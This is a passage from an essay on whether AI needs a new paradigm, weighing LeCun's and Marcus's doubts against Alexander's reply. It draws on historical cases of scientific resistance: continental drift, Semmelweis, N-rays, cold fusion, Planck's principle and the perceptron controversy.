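Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, thinks the missing ingredient is an understanding of the physical world. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta and raised about a billion dollars for a company that builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. According to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, he argues that language models do not reliably predict the consequences of actions. He supports his view with a sum, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out. A large language model reads 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, and a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, taking in about 2 megabytes a second through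 the eyes:

text: 20–30 trillion × 3 bytes ≈ 60–90 terabytes

vision: 16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

LeCun rounds both to 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. This doesn't follow, because most of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment earlier, and people born blind receive almost none of those 115 terabytes but still develop human intelligence. Leading models also train on images now, so a limit on text-only training would not apply to them.

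His comparison with driving is better. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. Kapoor and colleagues point out that self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers, so the comparison shows that machines learn much less efficiently than people, not that they can't learn. LeCun also said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI replays human knowledge except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Computers can check answers most easily in those two fields, so the exception may have more to do with how companies trained the models than with what language models can learn.

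In 2022 Marcus put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, while Alexander put it at 60%. Marcus gave an 80% chance that the solution would include symbol manipulation, in which a program works with explicit statements and rules, and Alexander gave 34%. Marcus was unusually clear about what he would count as a shift. One example was a system in which the language model is only one component, alongside others such as a memory for explicit statements that the system can read and change. The agents of 2026 partly fit this description, since they keep notes in files and run ordinary programs. Both camps could reasonably claim such a hybrid, as Marcus foresaw they might.

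### Alexander's reply

Alexander grants for the sake of argument that AI needs another paradigm, and denies that it must therefore take a long time. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that it ends within the next x years is

x ÷ (T + x).

Alexander estimates the chance of another equally large advance from the age of the last one. The chance is 50% within a period as long as that age, and 25% within a third of it. The transformer was nine years old, so he gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gives the same chance within about five years.

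He adds that a new paradigm need not interrupt progress. If language models stopped improving, the companies would try existing alternatives, and they own enough computers to scale up a successful one immediately. Progress would then continue from about the level language models had reached.

The first argument depends heavily on the starting date. Neural networks are also on Alexander's list, and counting from the 1950s would put the 25% point more than twenty years away. Even with his own dates, there is a 75% chance that the wait is longer. The second argument works best for methods that learn from data a computer can generate. Sutton wants robots to learn by trial and error over months, and a company can't speed that up just by buying more chips. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that AI researchers are worse than other scientists at finding new paradigms. Alexander himself says companies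 won't risk pursuing one while language models keep improving.

Still, he is right that "AI needs a new paradigm" doesn't by itself mean "AI will take decades". That conclusion also requires an estimate of how long the next paradigm will take.

### The AI effect and failed predictions

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This habit is called the AI effect, and believers in rapid progress sometimes cite it as evidence that sceptics are in denial. Few people had called language easy in 2015, but in October 2026 LeCun said, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), that language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world had not.

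But downgrading a test can be the right response. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue showed that a program could excel at chess and do nothing else, so people had good reason to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence.

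The defence against a charge of moving the goalposts is more convincing when somebody states the limits of a test before a machine passes it. As the University of Sydney's article points out, Humanity's Last Exam stated in advance that a high score would demonstrate expert performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself establish more than that. Someone who says the same about Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% on the exam is not moving the goalposts.

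Specific predictions that a model could never do something are easier to judge. In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023 chatbots answered such questions correctly, so his prediction was wrong, whether or not his wider argument is right.

The same year, Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if "GPT-10" could read whole novels, watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh. The model had to be just like GPT-3, only bigger. Current models have had so much additional training of other kinds that their performance can't show whether he was wrong, however well they discuss novels.

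Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. AFP reported that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie in a separate comparison that summer. The professionals' lead had fallen from about 20 points per question in spring 2025 to 0.26. This trend is evidence against the prediction, though a tie doesn't refute it.

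Enthusiasts have a poor record too. Pieraccini (2026), in *The AI Illusion*, recalls that speech researchers in the 1990s, himself included, kept promising natural conversation with machines within a few years. Bill Gates predicted at various times that speech recognition would be mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Natural conversation took nearly thirty years and a completely different technology. Pieraccini thinks language models are one of the most remarkable achievements in the history of computing, but expects other kinds of model to replace them eventually.

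### Humanity's First Exam

The models of late 2026 still make mistakes that would be very odd in a person of comparable ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

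The questions in Humanity's First Exam come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best, at 92.4%.

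Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The test also understates how well the models do on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only opening questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once and that it would seem absurd to get wrong.

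But a person who can count mugs seldom miscounts them because someone rearranged the table. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. These results give LeCun's argument some support, since the weakness is in vision rather than language, but they give little support to the claim that such models can't do these tasks at all. Each of the five best models solved every family of tasks at least once in four tries.

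## Why scientists have resisted new theories

LeCun, Marcus and other doubters give technical reasons for their views, which should be judged on their merits. People who see recent AI as a paradigm shift sometimes reply instead with a history that is too simple, in which experts always resisted new theories until they were proved wrong or died. Geologists were wrong to reject continental drift for about forty years, but physicists were right to give up on N-rays, a supposed new form of radiation, within about two years. Researchers who have tested the saying that science advances one funeral at a time have found little support for it in its usual form.

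### What counts as resistance

Resistance is opposition sustained partly by something other than the evidence. A sceptic doubts a claim because the evidence is thin, and doubts it less as the evidence improves. A scientist who has never seen the evidence, or lacks the training to interpret it, is just ignorant of it. Others object to a theory's consequences, such as possible harm to their patients or jobs, and may privately think the theory is true.

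Resistance and careful scepticism can be hard to tell apart from outside. *Scientific novelty beyond the experiment* makes this point about peer review, in which scientists judge each other's papers before publication. Conservative reviewers keep errors out of print, but they can also block good work when they lack objectivity, and the rejection letter may read the same in both cases. Being wrong about a theory is not enough to show resistance, since careful sceptics are sometimes wrong too. It helps to look at how people respond when the evidence changes, and whether they hold theories they like to the same standard.

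The American sociologist Bernard Barber made the best-known list of causes in *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961). He complained that scholars had written a great deal about opposition to science from churches and governments but very little about resistance from scientists themselves. The first cause he lists is that the theories scientists already hold make a new one look false. Another is their views about method. Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist of his day, for example, distrusted James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism because he could not model it mechanically. Barber also lists scientists' religious beliefs.

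The other causes are social. One is professional standing, which Barber illustrated with a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh. The British Association for the Advancement of Science received it without his name and rejected it as the work of a crank, then accepted it after learning that he wrote it. Another is specialisation, as when doctors were slow to listen to Louis Pasteur, who was a chemist. Scientists also form rival schools, and older scientists may resist the ideas of younger ones.

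Historians can use Barber's list to identify possible sources of resistance, but not to determine whether a given person was resisting, because several items on it can also be reasonable grounds for doubt. An established theory usually deserves some trust, and specialists do know more than outsiders about most things in their field.

### Wegener and the drifting continents

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (Pellegrini, 2019) sets out Wegener's evidence. The coasts on either side of the Atlantic fit together, and similar fossils and matching rock formations occur on continents that an ocean now separates. He also cited traces of ancient climates that did not suit the continents' present latitudes, and mistaken measurements that seemed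 to show Greenland moving west. The geographer Abraham Ortelius had suggested a similar idea in 1596, that earthquakes and floods tore America away from Europe and Africa.

But Wegener's timing was good, because the older theory had serious problems. Many geologists had thought that the earth was cooling and shrinking, and that mountains were wrinkles in its surface, like those on a drying apple. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess explained the shared fossils by supposing that land had once joined the southern continents and later collapsed to form ocean floor. In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes describes three findings that undermined this theory in the early twentieth century. The rocks of the Alps and the Appalachians had folded far more than any plausible shrinkage could explain. Radioactivity turned out to supply the earth with new heat. And measurements of gravity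 showed that continents float on denser material below (isostasy), so they could not simply sink and become ocean floor.

Geologists had fossil evidence that the continents had been connected and gravitational evidence that the connecting land could not have sunk. Wegener reconciled the two by proposing that the continents had moved sideways. This looks very much like a crisis in Kuhn's sense. A new theory was available, but most geologists rejected it.

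### Was the mechanism the problem?

Textbooks usually say that Wegener's theory was rejected because he could not explain how continents move. He imagined them as rigid rafts ploughing through a soft ocean floor. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys objected in the 1920s that the ocean floor is cold and has hills and valleys comparable to those on land. These would flatten out if the floor were not strong, and a floor that strong would stop a continent. The French geophysicist Xavier Le Pichon (2013), in *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics*, accepts this objection as decisive against Wegener's model. Le Pichon helped build the theory that replaced it, so he has no reason to favour Wegener's opponents.

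Oreskes nevertheless calls the textbook explanation false, because geologists debated several mechanisms at length. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. John Joly, an Irish geologist, thought radioactive heat melts that layer from time to time and frees the continents to move. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that the same heat drives slow currents in the mantle, the thick layer under the crust. The currents rise at mid-ocean ridges, carry the continents along and sink at the ocean deeps. Many geologists read and cited Holmes, and modern geologists accept a version of his explanation.

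Oreskes and Le Pichon disagree less than they seem to. Jeffreys had refuted Wegener's explanation of how continents move, but not the claim that they move. A geologist who knew Holmes's work in 1930 would have needed another reason to dismiss drift altogether.

### The American objections

Opposition to Wegener's theory of continental drift was fiercest in the United States. Oreskes (1999) recounts in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* that earth scientists there even called the theory "unscientific", and she traces their hostility to commitments they had made before they heard of Wegener.

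One reason American geologists resisted Wegener's theory of continental drift was his method. They admired what they called multiple working hypotheses, which meant collecting observations first and then weighing several explanations against them. Wegener seemed to them to have started with his answer and then looked for support.

Another was a model of isostasy named after John Henry Pratt, in which all blocks of crust reach down to the same depth D, and the higher ones stand higher because they are less dense. If a block has density ρ and rises to height h, then

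ρ(D + h) = the same value for every block.

The American geodesists John Hayford and William Bowie had used this model to predict the effects of isostasy across the United States very accurately. But moving continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which contradicts the model's assumption of a uniform depth. Drift was compatible with George Airy's rival model, in which thickness varies, but the Americans kept the model that had worked for them.

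They also relied on the principle that the present is the key to the past. If a rock contained fossils of tropical animals, they inferred a tropical climate. If land and sea had once been arranged quite differently, a continent in the tropics might not have had tropical animals, and many such inferences would be unreliable.

A model's accurate predictions are some evidence for it, and Hayford and Bowie's success was a fair reason to want strong proof before abandoning Pratt's model. The American response to a later theory is harder to defend. In the early 1930s Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, two eminent American geologists in their mid-seventies, proposed that narrow strips of land had once linked the continents and then sunk. Oreskes points out that the only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain. American geologists widely accepted the idea with almost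 no independent proof, though they had demanded a good deal of it from Wegener, and this double standard is the clearest sign of resistance in the whole episode.

Ignorance also contributed to the resistance to continental drift. According to *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, from the National Center for Science Education, few North American geologists worked on the Southern Hemisphere, so drift answered questions they were not asking. Historians often blame a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists for turning American geologists against Wegener, but Newman argues in *American Intransigence* (1995) that Americans had already discussed drift extensively before the symposium, and that the papers given there did not justify rejecting every version of the theory.

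### The new evidence

The first important new evidence came in the 1950s from palaeomagnetism, the study of the magnetic direction that rocks preserve from when they formed. Keith Runcorn's group in Britain used it to plot where the north magnetic pole seemed to have been at different times. The path plotted from European rocks differed consistently from the path plotted from North American rocks. The difference disappears if one assumes the two continents were once joined, and Runcorn, who had not believed in drift, changed his mind.

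Most geologists did not follow him. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* (Iseda, 1996) reports two explanations from historians. One is that most geologists knew too little about palaeomagnetism to appreciate the result. The other is that the specialists were divided, so others waited to see who would win. Neither explanation describes resistance, because the first is ignorance and the second is ordinary caution.

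The decisive evidence came from the sea floor, which the United States Navy was paying scientists to explore. They found a rift running along the mid-ocean ridges and much less sediment than an ocean as old as the continents should have collected. In 1960 Harry Hess of Princeton suggested that new sea floor forms at the ridges, spreads outwards and sinks back into the earth at the ocean trenches. The continents move with the sea floor instead of ploughing through it, which answers Jeffreys's objection.

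In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge, and independently Lawrence Morley in Canada, saw how to test this. The earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. If lava at the ridge records the field as it cools, the sea floor should consist of stripes with alternating magnetism, parallel to the ridge, and Morley added that the pattern should be the same on both sides. The stripes would also give the speed of spreading,

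v = d ÷ t,

where d is a stripe's distance from the ridge and t is the age of the reversal that it records. A stripe one million years old and 45 kilometres from the ridge would mean 4.5 centimetres a year. Two journals rejected Morley's paper. Vine and Matthews got theirs published, but Le Pichon, who read it at the time, remembers no serious debate about it.

Le Pichon was then at the Lamont Geological Observatory in New York, whose director, Maurice Ewing, did not believe that the continents move. In 1965 Le Pichon calculated how much heat should escape through the ocean floor if Hess was right. The answer was three times the measured amount, so he rejected Hess's theory in his doctoral thesis. The calculation and the measurements were both correct. Researchers worked out only after 1969 that the instruments did not record the missing heat because it was leaving in hot water that circulated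 through the crust. A year after Le Pichon, Dan McKenzie of Cambridge, who already believed in sea-floor spreading, did the same calculation and got an answer that fitted the measurements. He had assumed a mantle temperature of 550 °C. Le Pichon had used the more realistic 1,500 °C, so on this point he had followed the evidence more faithfully than McKenzie, even though he was wrong about the continents.

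Le Pichon defended his thesis in April 1966. Back at Lamont in May, he saw a magnetic profile that the research ship *Eltanin* had recorded across a thousand kilometres of the South Pacific. It was perfectly symmetrical about the mid-ocean ridge, and it matched the dates that colleagues had worked out from other evidence for reversals of the Earth's magnetic field. He went home and told his wife that the conclusions of his thesis were wrong.

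In November of that year the chairman of a conference in New York could not find a scientist to defend fixed continents. McKenzie, Robert Parker, Jason Morgan and Le Pichon then worked out the mathematics of rigid plates moving on a sphere, and published it in 1967 and 1968 as the theory now called plate tectonics. The physicist James Trefil estimates that the community changed its view in less than five years. Scientists accepted the theory before anyone had proved it. Undisturbed sediment in some ocean trenches seemed to contradict it until about 1970, drilling between 1968 and 1975 confirmed the age of the sea floor, and nobody measured the plates' movement directly until the 1980s.

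Le Pichon concludes that scientists switched when the new theory explained and predicted more than the old, and that adopting Hess's idea in 1960 would not have sped up science. Pellegrini distrusts accounts that explain such changes by evidence alone. He describes two "styles of thought", one based on a stable earth and the other on a changing earth, which had competed for centuries and shaped what each side found acceptable. His account fits the American reaction in the 1920s quite well, but it fits 1966 less well, because most people trained in the "stable" style gave it up within months of seeing the magnetic data. A few never did, including Ewing, who died in 1974 still hoping, according to Le Pichon, that one of his ships would bring back proof that the theory was wrong.

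### Semmelweis and childbed fever

The most popular story of scientific resistance comes from medicine. In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics and assigned women to one or the other mainly by the day they arrived. Doctors and medical students, who also dissected corpses, staffed the first clinic, and midwives staffed the second. From 1841 to 1846, 1,989 mothers died in 20,042 births at the first clinic, or 9.9%, compared with 691 in 17,791 at the second, or 3.9%. Most of these deaths were from childbed fever, an infection that follows delivery.

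Ignaz Semmelweis, a young Hungarian assistant in the first clinic, found the explanation in March 1847, when a colleague died of a very similar illness after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that doctors' hands were carrying matter from corpses to the mothers. In May he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths in the first clinic fell from 18.3% of births in April to 2.2% in June, and in 1848 the two clinics had almost the same death rate, at 1.27% and 1.33%.

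Historians have corrected much of the legend that vain doctors ignored these figures and drove Semmelweis mad. Alexander Gordon in Aberdeen (1795) and Oliver Wendell Holmes in Boston (1843) had already argued that doctors spread the disease. Some colleagues backed Semmelweis from the start and published his results for him. He wrote almost nothing himself for a decade, left Vienna abruptly in 1850 and published his book only in 1861. In *The Doctors' Plague* (2003), the surgeon Sherwin Nuland blames much of the failure on Semmelweis's own conduct, including open letters that called his opponents murderers. Semmelweis died in an asylum in 1865 of an infected wound that guards had probably given him, but nobody knows whether rejection caused his breakdown.

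The historian K. Codell Carter stresses that most critics of Semmelweis attacked his bolder claim, that every case of childbed fever was caused by decaying animal matter, rather than his claim about washing hands. Doctors knew of outbreaks in places where nobody dissected corpses, and Semmelweis could not show them the matter or explain how it worked. Death rates also varied widely for no known reason. The rate in the midwives' clinic fell from 7.6% in 1842 to 2.0% in 1845 without any chlorine, so a good year in one hospital was weaker evidence to doctors then than it seems now.

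That excuses some doubt about his theory, but not the failure to try chlorine, which was cheap and harmless. Doctors probably resisted the theory partly because accepting it meant accepting that they had killed patients. Gustav Michaelis, who ran the maternity hospital in Kiel, accepted it and introduced chlorine washing there. A cousin had recently died of the fever after he delivered her baby, and in 1848 he killed himself.

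### N-rays and cold fusion

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation and named it N-rays after the city. X-rays and radioactivity had both been discovered less than ten years earlier, so another such discovery seemed plausible. To detect the rays, Blondlot sat in a dark room and watched a faint spark or a glowing screen, which seemed to brighten slightly when the rays fell on it. By one widely repeated count, about 120 scientists published some 300 papers on N-rays, and the French Academy of Sciences gave Blondlot a valuable prize. When good physicists in Britain and Germany saw no change in brightness, supporters replied that the observer's eyes needed practice.

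The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in September 1904. Blondlot was using an aluminium prism to spread N-rays into a spectrum and reading off the positions of its lines. In the dark, Wood quietly removed the prism. Blondlot continued his readings as before, although nothing was now producing a spectrum. Wood reported this in the journal *Nature*, and research on the rays soon died out.

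Cold fusion lasted even less time. On 23 March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, told a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, in a jar at room temperature. They had used a palladium rod to pass electricity through heavy water, whose hydrogen is the heavier kind called deuterium. The jar gave out more heat than they could explain by chemistry. Fleischmann was among the world's leading electrochemists, and in April about 7,000 chemists in Dallas received Pons enthusiastically.

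Physicists objected with a short calculation. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules on average, and about half of the reactions emit a neutron. One watt of heat therefore requires

1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 trillion reactions a second,

and should produce nearly a trillion neutrons a second. Anyone who stood beside the jar would have received a fatal dose within hours. Fleischmann and Pons were well, and the neutrons that they reported were too few by a factor of many millions. Supporters could answer that this was an unknown kind of fusion, so the calculation was not conclusive. But careful teams at the California Institute of Technology, at MIT and at Harwell in England found neither the heat nor the radiation. Most physicists had dismissed the claim by early May. In 2019 a group funded by Google reported in *Nature* that several years of new experiments had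 found no sign of the effect either.

Barber's causes also contributed to these disputes, although the critics were right. Cold fusion set chemists against physicists, many of whom thought the chemists had strayed outside their field, and the argument over N-rays divided scientists partly by nationality.

| Claim | Support at first | Experts' main objection | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift (1912) | Matching coasts, fossils, rocks and climates | Continents cannot plough through a strong ocean floor | Magnetic stripes on the sea floor, 1966 |
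| Chlorine washing (1847) | A steep fall in deaths at one clinic | Fever also occurred where nobody dissected corpses | The germ theory of disease, from the 1860s |
| N-rays (1903) | Trained observers saw a faint glow brighten | Other good physicists saw nothing | Wood's removal of the prism, 1904 |
| Cold fusion (1989) | Unexplained heat | Far too few neutrons | Failed attempts to repeat it, 1989 |

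An expert who judged these claims after one year, by reputation and acclaim, would have done badly. He or she would have accepted N-rays, which do not exist, because they had an eminent proponent, a prize and a large literature behind them, and would have rejected continental drift, which was correct, because its proponent was a meteorologist writing about geology.

The type of evidence was a better guide. Wegener drew on evidence that researchers in several sciences had collected for other purposes, so no single mistake could explain all of it. Semmelweis compared two clinics, and their death rates converged when he changed the one thing he thought was responsible. Nearly all the evidence for N-rays depended on people judging a faint brightness they expected to see. The case for cold fusion rested on one difficult measurement of excess heat, and a predictable side effect was missing. Better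 tests strengthened the case for continental drift and hand-washing, but the N-rays and the excess heat disappeared when tested more carefully.

Much of the difference in timing comes from how hard each claim was to test. Wood needed an afternoon to test N-rays, and a chemistry department could set up a cold fusion experiment in a few weeks. Testing continental drift took ocean-going ships, new instruments and a magnetic timescale that did not exist before the 1960s. Resistance caused some of the forty-year delay, but for much of that time nobody had the means to settle the question.

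### Planck's principle and the age of scientists

Max Planck's remark about opponents dying, which Kuhn quoted, partly described his own experience. *Water ascent in trees and lianas*, an article on plant physiology that borrows the remark, reports Planck's complaint that his 1879 doctoral thesis made no impression. Hermann von Helmholtz apparently never read it, and Gustav Kirchhoff rejected it. But Helmholtz soon recognised the importance of the new thermodynamics and wrote to the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs to say so. Even in Planck's own case, then, at least one of the older men came to accept the new ideas.

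According to Planck's principle, older scientists accept new theories more slowly than younger ones, and a theory wins mainly because its opponents die. Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested the first claim in *Planck's Principle* (1978), using British scientists' reactions to Charles Darwin's theory of evolution in the ten years after he published it in 1859. Age explained less than a tenth of the variation in how soon they accepted it. In *Max Planck on innovation and age*, Fischer describes a later study of 78 scientists' written opinions from the same decade and reports that age had no influence. Together, the two studies suggest that age had little influence.

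Geologists' response to plate tectonics was the opposite of what Planck described. In 1988 the sociologist Peter Messeri found that older geologists had accepted the theory sooner than younger ones. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, an article about change in fiction that reviews this research, suggests that the older geologists could more easily risk an unorthodox opinion because their jobs were safer.

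Le Pichon, by contrast, recalls that most of those who developed the theory were about thirty, that McKenzie was twenty-five, and that many older scientists had to take back what they had said in public. The two accounts are compatible, because Le Pichon was describing the small group who made the discoveries and the famous men they annoyed, whereas Messeri studied who adopted the theory. People are also more likely to remember a famous man like Ewing than an unknown professor of sixty who read the papers and changed his mind.

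The second claim is false for plate tectonics. If a scientific career lasts forty years, about an eighth of a profession retires or dies in any five-year period. Geologists went from mostly rejecting drift to mostly accepting it in about five years, so the great majority of its new supporters must have been geologists who changed their minds. Replacement could matter more for a theory that takes fifty years to win acceptance. But by then nearly all its first opponents will have died whether or not anyone persuaded them, so their deaths alone don't show that replacement was why the theory won.

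### What happens when a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), a study of American medical research, is now the most often cited evidence for Planck's claim. From 12,935 leading life scientists, the study identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. For each paper that these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in their last five years of life, it used software to find all the papers on closely related subjects. It counted each resulting group of papers as a subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields.

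A subfield might grow or shrink for reasons unconnected with the death, so Azoulay and colleagues needed a comparison. They matched each dead scientist's paper with papers from the same journal and year by leading scientists of similar age who were still alive, with a similar number of authors and citations. One match paired two papers that appeared in *Science* in 1998, one from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, and one on hepatitis C by Alan Perelson and his co-authors. This produced 31,142 comparison subfields. The effect of a death is then, roughly,

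effect = (after ÷ before, where the star died) ÷ (after ÷ before, where the star lived) − 1.

Suppose outsiders' papers fell from 100 a year to 90 in fields whose star had died, and from 100 to 83 in fields whose star had lived. The effect would be an increase of about 8% (0.90 ÷ 0.83 − 1), even though output had fallen in both groups. Something similar did happen. On average, activity in both groups was already declining from a peak about two years before the death, and outsiders' work declined more slowly in fields whose star had died.

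After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total, excluding the star's own papers, rose by about 5%, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no change. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* mistakenly describes this result as the collapse of the subfields, but only the collaborators' output fell.

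The new papers came mainly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and judging by citations, they were unusually good. The number of newcomers' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by 38%, while the number of their least-cited papers did not increase. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on more recent research and were less likely to cite the star.

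Azoulay and colleagues found almost no sign that the stars had been suppressing rivals. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that award government research grants, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to compete with someone so dominant. The increase in outsiders' work was about 13% where the star had been cited more than the typical star in the study, against about 4% for the rest. There was weaker evidence that a star's former collaborators could keep outsiders away after the star's death, because outsiders' work increased less in fields where those collaborators sat on the grant panels.

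This study shows a barrier to entry, which can exist without anyone refusing to change their mind. It records who published on a subject, not what anyone believed, and the star may have been willing to hear a new idea that no outsider brought. The newcomers' papers also did not radically disrupt their subfields, as measured by whether later researchers stopped citing the older work. Azoulay and colleagues deliberately studied normal science, and they say that earlier tests gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept a new paradigm. They also warn against applying the result to sciences with a different structure, such as particle physics with its huge teams.

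Newer studies instead test whether scientists use newer ideas less as they age. Packalen and Bhattacharya, in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (2019), searched biomedical papers for words and phrases that had recently entered the literature. Younger researchers used them more. Teams with a young first author, who typically does the experiments, and an experienced senior author were the most likely to try new ideas. Cui, Wu and Evans, in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (2022), examined about 241 million papers from the past two centuries. As scientists aged, they cited older work and became more likely to criticise emerging work. Early success sped up this change, while moving to a new field or working with younger colleagues slowed it. Fields with a larger share of older scientists also replaced their ideas more slowly.

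Those are correlations, and a slow field may have older members because nothing new is attracting young scientists. They still support Planck's general suspicion of age better than anything in the history of evolution or plate tectonics does. A scientist who keeps citing twenty-year-old papers may not have read the new ones, rather than be resisting them, and a field full of such scientists would change slowly even if they were all easy to persuade.

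## Earlier disputes over neural networks

Experts have wrongly dismissed some claims about AI and wrongly believed others. Most researchers gave up on neural networks around 1970 and again in the 1990s, but today's language models are neural networks. In the 1980s, governments and companies spent heavily on expert systems and on a Japanese plan for intelligent computers, and the people who doubted that either would deliver were right.

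### What *Perceptrons* proved

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a neural network that learned to classify simple images. The US Navy paid for a hardware version with 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units and 8 output units. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the field, quotes a *New York Times* report that the finished machine was expected to "perceive, recognize and identify its surroundings without human training or control".

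Each unit in Rosenblatt's perceptron multiplied its inputs by weights, added the results and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. The machine learned only the weights between the intermediate units and the outputs. Rosenblatt proved that his training procedure would find suitable weights whenever they existed.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined what such machines could not do. The simplest example is a single unit that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Let x₁ and x₂ be the inputs (1 for on, 0 for off), w₁ and w₂ their weights, and θ the threshold. The unit switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, so the weights would have to satisfy four conditions:

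- both inputs off: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on: w₁ > θ
- only the second on: w₂ > θ
- both on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights will work.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. If the output unit gives each input a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 0.5, one active input brings the total to 1 and the output unit switches on. Two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off. Neural network researchers knew this well before 1969.

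Rosenblatt's machine already had intermediate units, so Minsky and Papert needed stronger theorems. They proved that to tell whether an image has an odd or even number of lit points, at least one intermediate unit must connect to every point. They also proved that to tell whether a figure is in one piece, the units need ever more connections as the image grows. Needing so many connections defeats the purpose of a machine meant to combine many small, local observations. An ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people are bad at these tasks too and can't see at a glance, for example, whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots.

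The book proved nothing comparable about networks with several layers of trainable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that this extension would be "sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important research problem. In practice, nobody had a good way to train such networks. A threshold unit is either on or off, so a small change to a weight in an early layer usually leaves the output unchanged, which gives no indication of whether the change was in the right direction.

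### How the dispute closed

Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that this reading came from the rise of symbolic AI, which programs computers with explicit symbols and rules. For his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), he interviewed about forty people, including Minsky and Papert.

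By his account, most of the people who could have answered the book had already stopped working on neural networks. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had moved on to antennas and telephone lines. The Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural network machine in 1966 and turned to a mobile robot controlled by symbolic programs. Its researchers needed up to two years to persuade ARPA, as DARPA was then called, to fund the robot, partly because some of those they had to convince disliked perceptrons. ARPA paid for about three quarters of American AI research between 1964 and 1974 and had chosen the symbolic approach. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons with much less money from the navy until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

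Minsky and Papert wanted to stop the perceptron work, partly, Papert said, because of the money and effort going into it. But in *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) complained that the usual history cast him in a romantic story. He pointed out that more than half of their book, *Perceptrons*, was about things perceptrons could do.

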